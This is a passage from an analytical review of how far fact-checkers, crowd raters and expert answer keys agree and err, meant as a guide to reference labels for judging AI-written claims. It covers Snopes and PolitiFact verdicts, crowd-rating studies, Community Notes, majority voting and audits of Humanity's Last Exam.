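| Snopes has ratings that PolitiFact lacks | 98 | Snopes can rate a claim "Miscaptioned", "Scam" or "Satire" |
| The outlets focused on different things | 59 | A pay rise for members of Congress |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot, or only one died that day |
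| One outlet published earlier | 13 | The rapper DMX had a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack: "Unproven", then "False" three days later |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 | Ben Carson on voter fraud |

The pay-rise claim was that members of Congress had voted in 2022 to raise their own pay by 21%. Snopes and PolitiFact both found that members' salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim "False". PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False", because a spending bill that year had increased the budgets for members' offices. Neither outlet disputed the salaries or the budgets, but they differed on whether the bigger office budgets made the claim partly true.

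The single contradiction was similar. Carson, a Republican politician, wrote in 2014 that anyone caught taking part in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Both outlets checked the claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought "anyone" meant immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True". PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and rated it "Mostly False". Both were reading the same sentence, so this could also have counted as a difference in focus, leaving no contradictions.

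Adjusting for focus after the fact is a problem because any two checkers who reach different verdicts from the same evidence must have given weight to different things. An outlet that overlooks an important fact will also appear to have had a different focus. Lee and colleagues could see both ratings when they sorted the pairs, and they discussed the doubtful ones until they all agreed, so another group of readers might have counted more contradictions.

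The other adjustments are not equally convincing. The one for differences between rating systems, which covers 98 pairs, is convincing. If Snopes labels a picture "Miscaptioned" and PolitiFact rates the claim about it false, they have found the same thing.

It is also right to remove the 57 pairs in which the claims were different, but Lee and colleagues looked for wrong matches only among the pairs whose ratings differed. In the test on Lim's data, a quarter of the program's matches were wrong. If that rate held here, about 187 of the 749 pairs were wrong matches, including about 130 with identical ratings. This is quite possible, since two outlets that rate most claims false will often give the same rating to unrelated claims. Removing only the 57 pairs raises the share of identical ratings from 70% to 75%, but removing the other 130 as well brings it back to 70%.

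The remaining 73 differences, over focus, timing and the meaning of "anyone", have explanations but are still differences. A benchmark with a "not enough information" label would treat "Unproven" and "False" as different answers. If we count these 73 as disagreements, accept the explanation about rating systems and leave out the wrong matches, Snopes and PolitiFact agreed on 87% to 89% of the claims they both checked. This is a rough estimate, but a better guide than 69.6% or one contradiction in 749. With only two labels, true and false, the figure would be somewhat higher, because cases like the pay rise would drop out.

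### What outlets choose to check and what they read

All these studies depend on statements that more than one outlet chose to check, and such statements are rare. They made up about one in ten statements in Lim's study and 6.4% of the Snopes claims in the study by Lee and colleagues. In the data of Altuncu and colleagues, about 6% of fact-checks covered a claim that another organisation had also checked.

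Professional fact-checkers leave most claims unchecked. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which tracks fact-checking projects, counted just over 1,300 claims that local American journalists checked in 2022 up to election day, and found that thousands more went unchecked. The number of projects has since fallen, by a net 23 worldwide in 2025, so claims checked by more than one project may become even rarer.

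Outlets also differ in how they choose which statements to check. According to Markowitz and colleagues, Snopes follows its readers' interests across many subjects, while FactCheck.org looks for claims of national significance. PolitiFact asks, among other things, whether a statement seems misleading or sounds wrong. A statement that two outlets choose is usually prominent and suspicious, and people have often written about it already, so both outlets should find it fairly easy to reach a verdict.

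The filters also skew the mix of verdicts. In *TSVer* (2025), a test set of 304 numerical claims from 41 fact-checking sites, 54% were refuted. If Snopes and PolitiFact assigned verdicts at random but kept their usual shares of true verdicts (29% and 11%), they would still agree about two thirds of the time on whether a claim was at least mostly true.

Selection could also lower agreement. Political statements are sometimes deliberately ambiguous, but a chatbot has no motive to be ambiguous when it adds a detail about ambulance fees, so some of the disagreements Lim found might not arise with AI answers. Either way, agreement rates for claims that journalists picked because they looked wrong may not hold for AI answers.

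The other problem is that fact-checkers read one another. According to the American Press Institute, they link to and cite each other's reporting, even when they reach different conclusions. PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the one Snopes had published three days earlier, though PolitiFact reached a firmer verdict. But a journalist who starts from a competitor's article also starts from its sources and its reading of the claim, and may repeat its mistakes. Readers cannot tell from the ratings alone whether two matching verdicts come from separate investigations.

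Markowitz and colleagues ran a small test to try to rule out copying. The four researchers separately checked ten statements that both PolitiFact and the Post had rated, without using any fact-checking site. They all agreed on eight. On the other two, one of the four suspected that the statement was false but found the evidence too ambiguous to say so. This suggests the published verdicts were sound, although the researchers presumably knew that both outlets had found fault with the statements.

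### Professionals who check the same claims separately

Agreement is lower when researchers choose the claims and professionals judge them separately. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers each researched the same 207 news articles and reached a kappa of only 0.38.

The specialists who judged AI-written claims for Wilde and colleagues had fact-checking experience and had led the work on the guidelines. Agreement between them (alpha) was 0.47 on the roughly 200 claims used to develop the AI checker and 0.39 on the test claims. Revised guidelines raised alpha from 0.74 to 0.82 on another task in the same project, deciding what type of source an answer cited, but agreement on whether claims were true stayed low even under the final guidelines.

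Medical experts also had trouble agreeing in *Decide less, communicate more* (2025). Five of them judged the same five claims using the same abstracts of research papers. The researchers had revised the task several times in response to the experts' comments, but agreement remained low on everything the experts labeled. However, all five concluded that none of the abstracts was relevant to three of the claims. Five claims is a very small sample, but differences in searching cannot explain the disagreement because everyone had the same evidence.

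These coefficients correct for chance in different ways, so the kappa of 0.77 for *TSVer* and the alpha of 0.39 make the difference in agreement look much larger than it is. *TSVer* uses a version of kappa that assumes chance would spread verdicts evenly over the four labels, however common each label really is. A value of 0.77 then means that the annotators gave the same verdict about 83% of the time. The experts of Wilde and colleagues agreed roughly 80% of the time, and would score about 0.6 on the same version of kappa. The *TSVer* annotators still did better, because agreeing by accident is harder with four labels than with two.

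Someone who checks a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as these professionals. They have to judge whatever claims it contains, including obscure or vague ones that a newsroom would skip, and usually have no earlier fact-check to start from. They also have to choose from a fixed set of labels, whereas a journalist can explain in the text that salaries stayed the same but office budgets rose.

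Editing explains part of the gap between the two kinds of study, however, because Allen and colleagues and Wilde and colleagues measured agreement between individual fact-checkers before anyone reviewed their verdicts or settled their differences. A developer who pays for one verdict per claim should expect the lower level of agreement.

How much this matters depends on whether the professionals are making mistakes or applying different standards for what counts as true. Suppose two experts read the same evidence on 100 claims and agree that it clearly supports 70, clearly contradicts 10 and partly supports the other 20. The stricter expert calls those 20 false and the more lenient one calls them true. They give the same verdict on 80% of the claims, and their alpha is about 0.38, almost the same as in the study by Wilde and colleagues, even though they differ only in how they label partly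 supported claims. Two experts who each made independent mistakes on 11% of the claims would also agree about 80% of the time.

The percentages can't show which of these two situations applies, but the experts' reasons can. In the study by Wilde and colleagues, those reasons suggest that the experts disagreed mostly because some were stricter than others. The pay-rise case and the poor agreement on "Half True" and "Mostly False" also suggest differences in strictness. These differences are hard to eliminate. The experts in that study had a rule for doubtful cases but still applied it differently.

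The evidence favours using professional fact-checkers as the standard for clear-cut claims, where they seldom contradict each other about the facts. It gives much less support to using one professional's true-or-false label as the answer for a borderline claim, because another competent professional might well have chosen the other label. An AI checker that disagrees with the label on such a claim has not necessarily made a mistake.

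## How accurate lay checkers are, alone and in groups

Professional fact-checkers are scarce and slow, so researchers often pay online workers to judge claims instead. A single worker is clearly a worse checker than a professional. Researchers disagree about whether a group of workers can match a professional, partly because they have measured professionals in different ways.

### A crowd against three professionals

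Allen and colleagues, whose three professionals reached a kappa of only 0.38, studied whether crowds could help social media companies find false stories. Facebook gave them 796 links that its systems had flagged for reasons such as spreading widely or seeming likely to mislead, but they could not inspect how it had chosen them. The researchers dropped dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then drew 207 at random from the remaining 463.

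The professionals were freelancers with more than 2,000 hours of fact-checking experience between them. Each read all 207 articles in full and researched the main claim online. The 1,128 lay raters were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw only the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles, did no research, and spent an average of 36 seconds per article. Half also saw which site had published each article. Everyone rated the articles on seven scales, such as accuracy and lack of bias, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings into one score.

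The professionals' scores had an average correlation of 0.62. They also labelled each article true, misleading, false or "not sure". All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Two professionals picked at random would have given the same label about 63% of the time. The researchers discussed the disagreements with the professionals after a trial round and found reasoned differences of opinion and no sign of sloppy work.

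Allen and colleagues concluded that a small crowd can match professional fact-checkers. They simulated crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and compared each crowd's average score with the average of the three professionals. When raters knew the publisher, a crowd of eight reached a correlation of 0.58, which was not significantly below the professionals' correlation with one another, 0.62. It took twelve raters to do about as well without the publisher's name. A crowd of 22 who knew the publisher reached 0.66, significantly higher than the professionals' 0.62.

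The crowd did worse on articles that divided the professionals. The researchers used the scores of 26 raters to predict whether the professionals' most common label was "true". They estimated that the prediction would be right 82.6% of the time when the three professionals were unanimous and 74.2% of the time when they weren't. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the label on a disputed article depends on which three professionals judged it. But even on the unanimous articles, the crowd was wrong about one time in six. Its accuracy also depended on the professionals' labels, because the researchers used them to choose the minimum score that counted as "true".

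### Whether the crowd really matched them

Comparing 0.66 with 0.62 gives the crowd an unfair advantage. The professionals' figure measures how well one professional predicts another, while the crowd's measures how well it predicts the average of three. The average is easier to predict because the professionals' individual quirks partly cancel out. A fairer test would compare the crowd with a fourth professional predicting the same average.

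We can estimate this if we treat professionals as interchangeable, so that their scores are equally spread out and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The average of three then has a variance of (1 + 2*r*)/3 times that of a single professional, while its covariance with a newcomer's scores is the same as for a single professional. The newcomer's correlation with the average is therefore:

*r* × √(3 / (1 + 2*r*))

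With *r* = 0.62, the square root is about 1.16, so one more professional would probably have reached 0.72. The crowd of 22 did somewhat worse, at 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.71). Dividing 0.66 by 1.16 gives the crowd's likely correlation with a single professional, 0.57, compared with 0.62 for another professional.

The formula fits other data well. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had four journalists rate a larger set of articles. The ratings of any two journalists had a correlation of 0.65 on average. From this, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.74 between one journalist's ratings and the average of the other three. The actual correlation was 0.73.

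Allen and colleagues also made the fairer comparison, in a supplement that scores the crowd against one professional at a time. According to Resnick and colleagues, even fifty lay raters did slightly worse in that comparison than a single professional. It is therefore too strong to say that the crowd "matches" professionals, although the gap is small given that the lay raters spent half a minute on a headline and a sentence.

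The benchmark is uncertain because it rests on three professionals, whose correlations with one another ranged from 0.53 to 0.81. They agreed less on political articles (0.56) than on the rest (0.69), while the crowd agreed with them equally well on both. If we assume the crowd's correlation was 0.66 in each case, it did about as well as a fourth professional would have on politics (0.67) and clearly worse on everything else (0.77). The crowd looks stronger on politics because the professionals were less consistent there.

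### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, gave crowds a harder task. They collected 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites that were left-leaning, right-leaning or without a clear slant. Professional fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans judged each article within 72 hours of publication, often before anyone had published a fact-check. The researchers used the professionals' most common verdict as the reference label.

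Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* reports that the most common answer in a crowd was right less than 63% of the time, whether the crowd was random or politically balanced. Crowds of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%. A single professional agreed with the most common verdict of the other professionals 72.8% of the time. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers came closer, scoring 68% against the professionals' 69.4% on the articles used for that test. The professionals did only online research, and the team expected them to do better if they could also call sources.

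Resnick and colleagues doubted that this shows a real difference. They put the crowd at 62% and the professional at 69%, and noted that with only 135 articles, chance could have shifted either score by about eight points. They also scored the professional against a smaller panel than they used for the crowd, because they had to leave out the professional's own verdict. That probably lowered the professional's score, though the rule for breaking ties could have raised it.

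Their own study used 368 articles from the two earlier projects. In each of three conditions, 54 lay raters judged how misleading each article was. The study tested every group, lay or professional, on how well it predicted the rating of one journalist outside the group, which avoids the imbalance in Allen and colleagues' main comparison. A journalist's ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with those of a lay rater who only read the article, 0.52 with those of a lay rater who also searched for evidence, and 0.65 with those of another journalist. The table shows how many lay raters had to be averaged to predict a journalist's rating as well as one, two or three other journalists did.

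| What each lay rater did | To equal one journalist | To equal two | To equal three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 8 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Read it and searched for evidence | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Read it and reviewed links that other raters had found | 4 | 14 | More than 54 |

These results are much better for crowds, and the choice of articles does not explain them. On 98 articles from the low-quality sites, groups of 19 or more lay raters still did better than three journalists. Timing may explain part of the difference from Godel and colleagues' results, since Resnick's raters saw the articles weeks or months after publication, when corrections were easier to find.

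Selection probably also helped. Resnick and colleagues admitted only people who passed a quiz on the instructions and a short test of political knowledge. Of those assigned to the search condition, 28% got through, compared with 41% of those who only had to read, so the searchers may have been more careful to begin with. A developer could screen workers in the same way, but should not expect these results from unscreened workers.

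A crowd can also predict a journalist's judgment better than three other journalists do without being right more often than they are. If journalists and the public share a misconception, this test counts the crowd's error as a correct answer.

### When lay checkers search the web

Searching online does not always make lay checkers more accurate. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles with and without looking for evidence online. In the first, people who had not been told to search rated false or misleading articles as true about 30% of the time. Telling people to search raised this rate by 5.7 percentage points.

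In the second experiment, the same people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed in the other direction. The researchers found similar effects with the same articles months later, and with articles about Covid.

The fifth experiment recorded what Google showed people. When they searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one news site that NewsGuard, a company that rates such sites, considered unreliable; 15% did when they searched about a true one. Searches that used the false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Searches that included "famine" without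 "engineered" returned no unreliable sites, but 63% of those that included "engineered famine" returned at least one.

People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe the false article than people who had not searched. This fits the theory that bad search results mislead people, although those who got better results may already have been more skilled.

Aslett and colleagues could not wait for published fact-checks, so they hired six professionals from national media organisations and paid them $10 per article. A different six rated the articles in the last two experiments. Most articles received five verdicts, and the most common verdict became the article's label. Agreement among the checkers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, which the researchers call quite low.

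The professionals' disagreement matters for the main finding that searching increased belief in false articles. The researchers repeated the analysis using only false articles whose label would have stayed the same if any one professional had changed their mind. Searching still increased belief, but in two of the four experiments analysed this way, the effect on true-or-false verdicts was no longer statistically significant. The effect was also weaker for the articles that professionals most agreed were false. Some people who switched to "true" after searching may have found the same evidence as a professional who had been outvoted.

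Searching made people more likely to believe true articles as well as false ones. In the first experiment, belief in true articles rose by 7.2 points, and people judged nearly three times as many true articles as false ones. If we count people as right when they believe a true article or do not believe a false one, searching raised overall accuracy in that experiment by nearly four points. The same calculation gives a gain of about seven points in the fifth experiment (where far more people dropped out of the search group) and roughly none in the second.

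This helps reconcile the results with those of Resnick and colleagues, who measured how well ratings tracked a journalist's across true and false articles together. Someone checking AI answers will usually also see more true claims than false ones. Searching may well improve their overall score while causing them to miss more of the false claims they were hired to find. The danger may be smaller than with viral stories, however, since a network of websites is unlikely to repeat a chatbot's mistake about ambulance fees.

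### Community Notes

The best-known system of lay fact-checking is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes about posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. A note appears publicly only if people who have disagreed about other notes agree that it is helpful. YouTube piloted a similar system in 2024, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its expert fact-checking programme with Community Notes, according to *Trust the crowd*, a 2026 study of how persuasive such notes are.

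A fact-check can persuade people without being accurate, and research has often focused on qualities other than accuracy. *Findings appendix for “Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths”* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) summarises 21 studies of fact-checking on social media under the headings of trust, scalability and impact, with no separate heading for accuracy.

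Wack and Warren offer indirect evidence from 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. By October, volunteers had written notes on 15.6% of these posts, but X was showing a note on only 3.3%. X showed notes on 7.0% of the posts Grok had rated false and 1.6% of those it had rated true. These rates imply that, among posts with a clear verdict, about four fifths of the visible notes were on posts rated false. More than a third of the visible notes on posts rated true added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. So at most about one in eight of these visible notes contradicted Grok's verdict on the main claim.

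Grok is not a very reliable standard, though. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The professionals agreed with one another only slightly more often, at 59.3%.

If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, visible notes are fairly accurate but miss more than nine in ten of the false posts that people asked about. They also arrive late, with the median visible note appearing 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree probably filters out many bad notes, but it leaves most posts without a verdict.

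The notes are hard to use as reference labels because X never displays one saying that a post is accurate, however helpful people find it. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study, and X showed none of them. A dataset built from visible notes would therefore contain almost nothing but misleading posts, and a researcher could not assume that posts without a note were true.

Some notes also draw on professional fact-checks. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, analysed 664,000 English notes written up to January 2025 and found that at least 5% linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. These links were more common in notes about health, science and scams, and in notes on claims tied to a wider conspiracy theory.

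Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checking, which goes further than their figures, since about 93% of helpful notes had no link to a fact-check. Notes that do cite one are not independent of the professionals' verdicts. The true dependence could be greater than the links suggest, because a volunteer may read a fact-check and then cite only the documents it used. The difference between 7% and 1% does not show that fact-checks made the notes more accurate, because raters may simply prefer notes with a recognisable source.

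People no longer write all of the notes. Eight AI accounts write between 5% and 10% of the notes that become visible each day, according to an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, reported in Columbia Journalism Review.

### When a majority vote helps

Developers who use lay checkers commonly hire several for each claim and take the majority verdict. If five people judge a claim independently and each has a 75% chance of being right, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

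0.75⁵ + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² ≈ 0.24 + 0.40 + 0.26 = 0.90

Five mediocre checkers would then be as accurate as one who is right 90% of the time. But if a claim is so misleading that each person has only a 25% chance of judging it correctly, the majority of five will be right only 10% of the time.

In practice, the gain from taking a majority vote can be much smaller. Jain and colleagues had online raters judge sentences written by AI. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. A majority of just three equally accurate raters would have been right 84% of the time if their errors were independent, so the raters' mistakes must have fallen largely on the same sentences.

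A made-up example gives almost the same figures. Suppose each checker has an 87.5% chance of being right on each of 80 claims, and a 25% chance on each of another 20 that mislead most people.

| Type of claim | Number of claims | One checker gets right | A majority of five gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people judge it correctly | 80 | 70 | 79 |
| Most people judge it wrongly | 20 | 5 | 2 |
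| All claims | 100 | 75 | 81 |

Voting removes nearly all the scattered mistakes on the first 80 claims but makes the result worse on the other 20. Hiring fifty checkers instead of five would not help, because the total would settle at about 80. On some of the 20, the reference label could be wrong and most people right, but it is impossible to tell which ones from the scores alone.

Sharing evidence can lead raters to make the same mistakes. When Resnick and colleagues gave raters links that others had found, those raters agreed with one another more than raters who searched for themselves, and the ratings of conservatives and liberals were closer. Individually, they were at least as good at predicting a journalist's rating. But in groups of five or more, the raters who had searched separately predicted it better, even though they agreed with one another less.

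Scattered mistakes do much less harm. Allen and colleagues kept only the raters who scored above the median on political knowledge or on a test of reflective thinking. With 26 raters per article, this made no significant difference, because the weaker raters' errors mostly cancelled out. But it roughly halved the number of raters needed to reach the professionals' level of agreement, so screening mainly helps when a developer can afford only a few checkers per claim.

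Supporters of the AI-first view are right to distrust an answer key that depends on one paid annotator per claim. On most claims, several screened checkers who search separately are a reasonable substitute for a professional, so they can supply some of the human skill that the combination view relies on. On claims that mislead most people, adding more checkers of the same kind will not help. The group needs a checker who makes different mistakes, such as a subject expert or an AI.

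## Errors in human labels on AI-written text

Checkers can agree on a label that is wrong, or on a label for a claim that has no single right answer because nobody has specified the date or sources to judge it by. Neither problem shows up in agreement figures. To find such labels, researchers audit labels against the evidence, often using AI models to pick out the doubtful ones.

### Passing summaries that are mostly right

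Many test sets for AI-written text consist of summaries, each with a single label, "faithful" or "unfaithful". A summary is faithful only if the source document supports every sentence in it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people call a summary faithful even when the source supports only most of it.

The test sets had no human verdicts on individual sentences, so Zhang and colleagues had five fairly small language models judge each sentence, giving 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. The researchers then took the minimum and the mean of the scores for each summary. The minimum matches the official rule, because it is 1 only if every sentence gets a 1. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with two supported sentences out of three scores 0.67. If human labelers follow the rule, their labels should correlate more closely with the minimum than with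 the mean.

Suppose every summary has three sentences, each sentence independently has an 80% chance of being supported, and the AI judges them all correctly. If people follow the rule and pass a summary only when all three sentences are supported, their labels will have a correlation of 1 with the minimum of the AI's sentence scores and 0.89 with the mean. If they instead pass any summary with at least two supported sentences, the correlations are 0.35 with the minimum and 0.73 with the mean.

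Zhang and colleagues ran this test on four widely used test sets. They also looked for suspicious summaries, those labeled "faithful" even though all five models rejected at least one sentence. A reviewer read up to 25 of these summaries per test set and checked the rejected sentences against the source.

| Test set | Models for which the mean fitted the labels better | "Faithful" summaries that were suspicious | Rejected sentences that the reviewer confirmed as errors |
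|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Some of the confirmed errors are real mistakes that a reader could easily miss. In one summary, Barcelona were six points clear, but the article was about a manager six games away from winning the title. Others matter less, such as the unsupported sentence "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", which was picked up from the web page.

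The "faithful" summaries in HaluEval are the reference summaries that came with CNN and Daily Mail articles. The makers of the test set assumed they were accurate and nobody judged them, so the HaluEval result is not evidence about human checkers. That leaves AggreFact-Other as the only set of human labels on which the results for all five models went in the same direction. Its summaries were hard to split into sentences. An annotator found that 54% of the pieces in a random sample were fragments or too unclear to judge, so the 40% in the table may be too high.

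The test also depends on the accuracy of the AI models. A single wrong 0 changes the minimum completely but barely moves the mean, so an inaccurate model can make it look as if people are averaging when they are not. Zhang and colleagues calculated what share of sentences a model could misjudge before this became a problem, and compared that limit with error rates estimated from 25 summaries per test set. Every estimate was below the limit. They write that the confidence intervals were too, but in their detailed results for AggreFact-CNN, the limit was 17.5% and every model's interval extended to at least 22%.

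The manual review is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the correlations, but it is small. It covered 51 sentences outside HaluEval, and the reviewers confirmed 37 of them. The reviewers were the paper's own authors. The screen hid the models' verdicts from them, but they reviewed only sentences that all five models had rejected, so they presumably knew the verdicts anyway.

Labels can also fit the mean slightly better than the minimum because people overlook unsupported sentences, even if they don't average. If people tried to apply the rule but missed half of the unsupported sentences, their labels in the three-sentence example would have a correlation of 0.62 with the minimum and 0.63 with the mean. The test can therefore show that labels depart from the rule, but not whether people have a more lenient standard or miss unsupported sentences.

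People also miss errors when they label one sentence at a time. In two further test sets, people had labelled single sentences, and Zhang and colleagues used a language model to split each sentence into about five smaller statements. All five judging models rejected at least one statement in 14% of the sentences people had passed in the first set, and in 10% in the second. The reviewer checked ten of these cases from each set and confirmed an error in four from the first and five from the second. One sentence gave the number of a resolution as 20-0386 when it was 21-0386. Another reported unanimous support for a resolution, when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". If these small samples are representative, about one in 20 of the sentences that people passed contains an error of this kind.

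### Labels that depend on a date and a set of sources

A careful checker still needs to know which date and which sources to use. In Niwa and colleagues' data, the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee is labelled "refuted" as of 15 February 2026, based on a passage saying that users currently pay nothing. If Japan introduced a charge the following year, the claim would become true. An AI checker that used current information would then be marked wrong if the label had no date.

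The choice of sources matters just as much. Treatment at the receiving hospital may cost money, so a checker who found only a page about hospital bills might reasonably conclude that the ambulance claim was true. Two competent checkers could label this claim differently without either misreading anything.

Niwa and colleagues avoided this by fixing the date and the set of pages in advance. They used the day they collected the evidence as the date, unless the claim named a time. This mattered most for the 21 of the 85 questions whose answers could change within a year.

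A label assigned under fixed conditions has a definite meaning but can still be wrong. "Not enough information" means that up to ten web pages did not settle the claim, but someone who could open a PDF or phone a ministry might have settled it. The rule for denials can have the opposite effect, leading annotators to accept a claim too readily. If a claim was that the Japan Meteorological Agency had *not* announced something, and none of the pages mentioned such an announcement, the annotators marked the claim as supported, even though a wider search might have found the announcement.

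The procedure could also cause all three annotators to make the same mistake. They went through the pages in a set order and stopped as soon as they could decide. If an outdated page came near the top, all three could rely on it without opening the newer page further down.

The published figures don't show how often this happened. The rule for merging the three verdicts settled 98% of the labels, but it also settled disagreements, so the figure mainly shows that the annotators were rarely tied between "supported" and "refuted". Niwa and colleagues do not report how often all three gave the same label. The 94% agreement among annotators who were given the original passage can't replace that figure, and it is least informative about claims marked "not enough information", which had no such passage and depended most on the search.

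Some claims have no right answer under any date or source rule. The annotators unanimously set aside 175 claims, or 9%, as impossible to evaluate. One example in their guidelines is the claim that the Japanese government allocates "a large budget" to scholarships for foreign students. Its truth depends on what the reader considers large, whereas a figure in yen could be checked. The real number is probably higher than 175, because this label counted only when all three annotators chose it. If only two did, the third could decide the claim's label alone.

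Niwa and colleagues also recorded whether each claim answered the question directly or only added detail. Among the claims the annotators could judge true or false, 22% of the direct answers were false, about the same share as for the added details. The distinction matters for interpreting averaging bias, because a person who passes an answer with one wrong detail may be applying a sensible standard, although not the one in the instructions. Someone who only counts correct sentences would also pass an answer that gets every detail right but the main point wrong. Researchers can tell these two cases apart if they label importance separately, but not from a single verdict on the whole answer.

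### Audits of expert answer keys

Better-qualified people also make mistakes. Specialists wrote the questions and answers for Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, science, engineering and the humanities. Its answer key serves the same purpose as fact-checking labels, although the questions are not claims by an AI. Several groups have audited the key.

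In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used human review and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it found that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading in light of published research. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. A likely reason for the errors is that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

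The test's organisers reported lower figures than FutureHouse's 29%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts expert disagreement with the answer key at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, and at 15.4% for the whole test. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, so much of the difference from FutureHouse's figure may come from how many objections it takes to call an answer wrong.

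All these rates are probably higher than for an ordinary answer key, because the organisers accepted only questions that leading AI models had failed. A question with a wrong answer in the key nearly always passes that filter, since a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong answers in the key, and the models can solve 80% of the rest. Out of 100 submissions, the five faulty questions and 19 correct ones pass the filter, so about 21% of the finished test is wrong. Similarly, if researchers look only at claims where an AI checker disagrees with the human label, wrong labels will be much more common than in the dataset as a whole.

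In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then decided which questions to accept unchanged. When a question seemed faulty but fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and an internal expert settled on a final version.

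Of the 2,500 questions, 668 (27%) passed unchanged. The experts revised 1,143 and could not reach a conclusion on the other 689. Many of the revisions corrected only the written solution, which has no effect on a model's score, so not all of the remaining 73% had wrong answers.

The models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions were faulty. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 percentage points on the questions where the experts changed the wording or the answer, and by 10 points on the whole test. If nothing else changed, those questions make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the test. The scores of four of the other six models give the same share, and those of the other two give 24% and 29%. Roughly a quarter of the questions therefore had a fault that could affect the score, and there may be more among the 689 that the experts could not resolve.

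The seven models scored between 8% and 20% on the faulty questions before the corrections and between 43% and 52% afterwards. Some of this increase may be artificial, because the experts could see the models' answers and AI-written proposals for repairs, which may have biased their corrections towards those answers. However, the experts do not seem to have favoured their own company's model, Qwen, since its gain was in the middle of the range.

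Many of the corrections are clear. For example, the original key placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of a nerve that moves the eye, in the reticular formation. The experts changed this to the midbrain, where that nerve begins. Another correction, about speculative decoding, is debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words, which the target model then accepts or rejects. The question was what share of the proposals the target model would be expected to accept if the same model were used for both. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips carry out the two steps slightly differently. The experts changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. The right answer depends on whether the question was about the algorithm or about real hardware.

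The mix of wrong answers and unclear questions varied by subject. Among the mathematics and biology questions that did not pass the first check, more than 92% were well posed, but 37% to 38% had a wrong answer. In engineering and the humanities, the experts usually could not tell whether the answer was right. This is partly because the team attempted repairs only in subjects where experts could reliably settle what was correct.

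### Which errors more checkers would fix

Whether adding annotators would correct a wrong label depends on what caused the error. This matters because annotation is expensive. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim on three annotators.

| Cause | Example | Effect of adding checkers | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Overlooking a wrong digit in a resolution number | Helps if one objection leads to a second look | Adjudication of every objection |
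| Shared bias | Passing a summary because most of it is right | Repeats the error | Separate verdicts on each statement, or a different kind of checker |
| Unclear question | Judging whether a budget is "large" | Reveals the problem but does not solve it | A figure, a date or a rule about sources |

A majority vote can miss even slips, which seem the easiest errors to fix. Suppose three people each have a 50% chance of noticing the wrong digit in the resolution number. The majority will miss it half the time, no better than one person, but all three will miss it only one time in eight. Extra checkers therefore help much more if a single objection reopens the question. It should not change the label, though, since a lone objector may also be wrong. When Phan and colleagues counted every answer with even one dissenter, the share of disputed answers rose by seven percentage points, and some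 of those answers were presumably correct.

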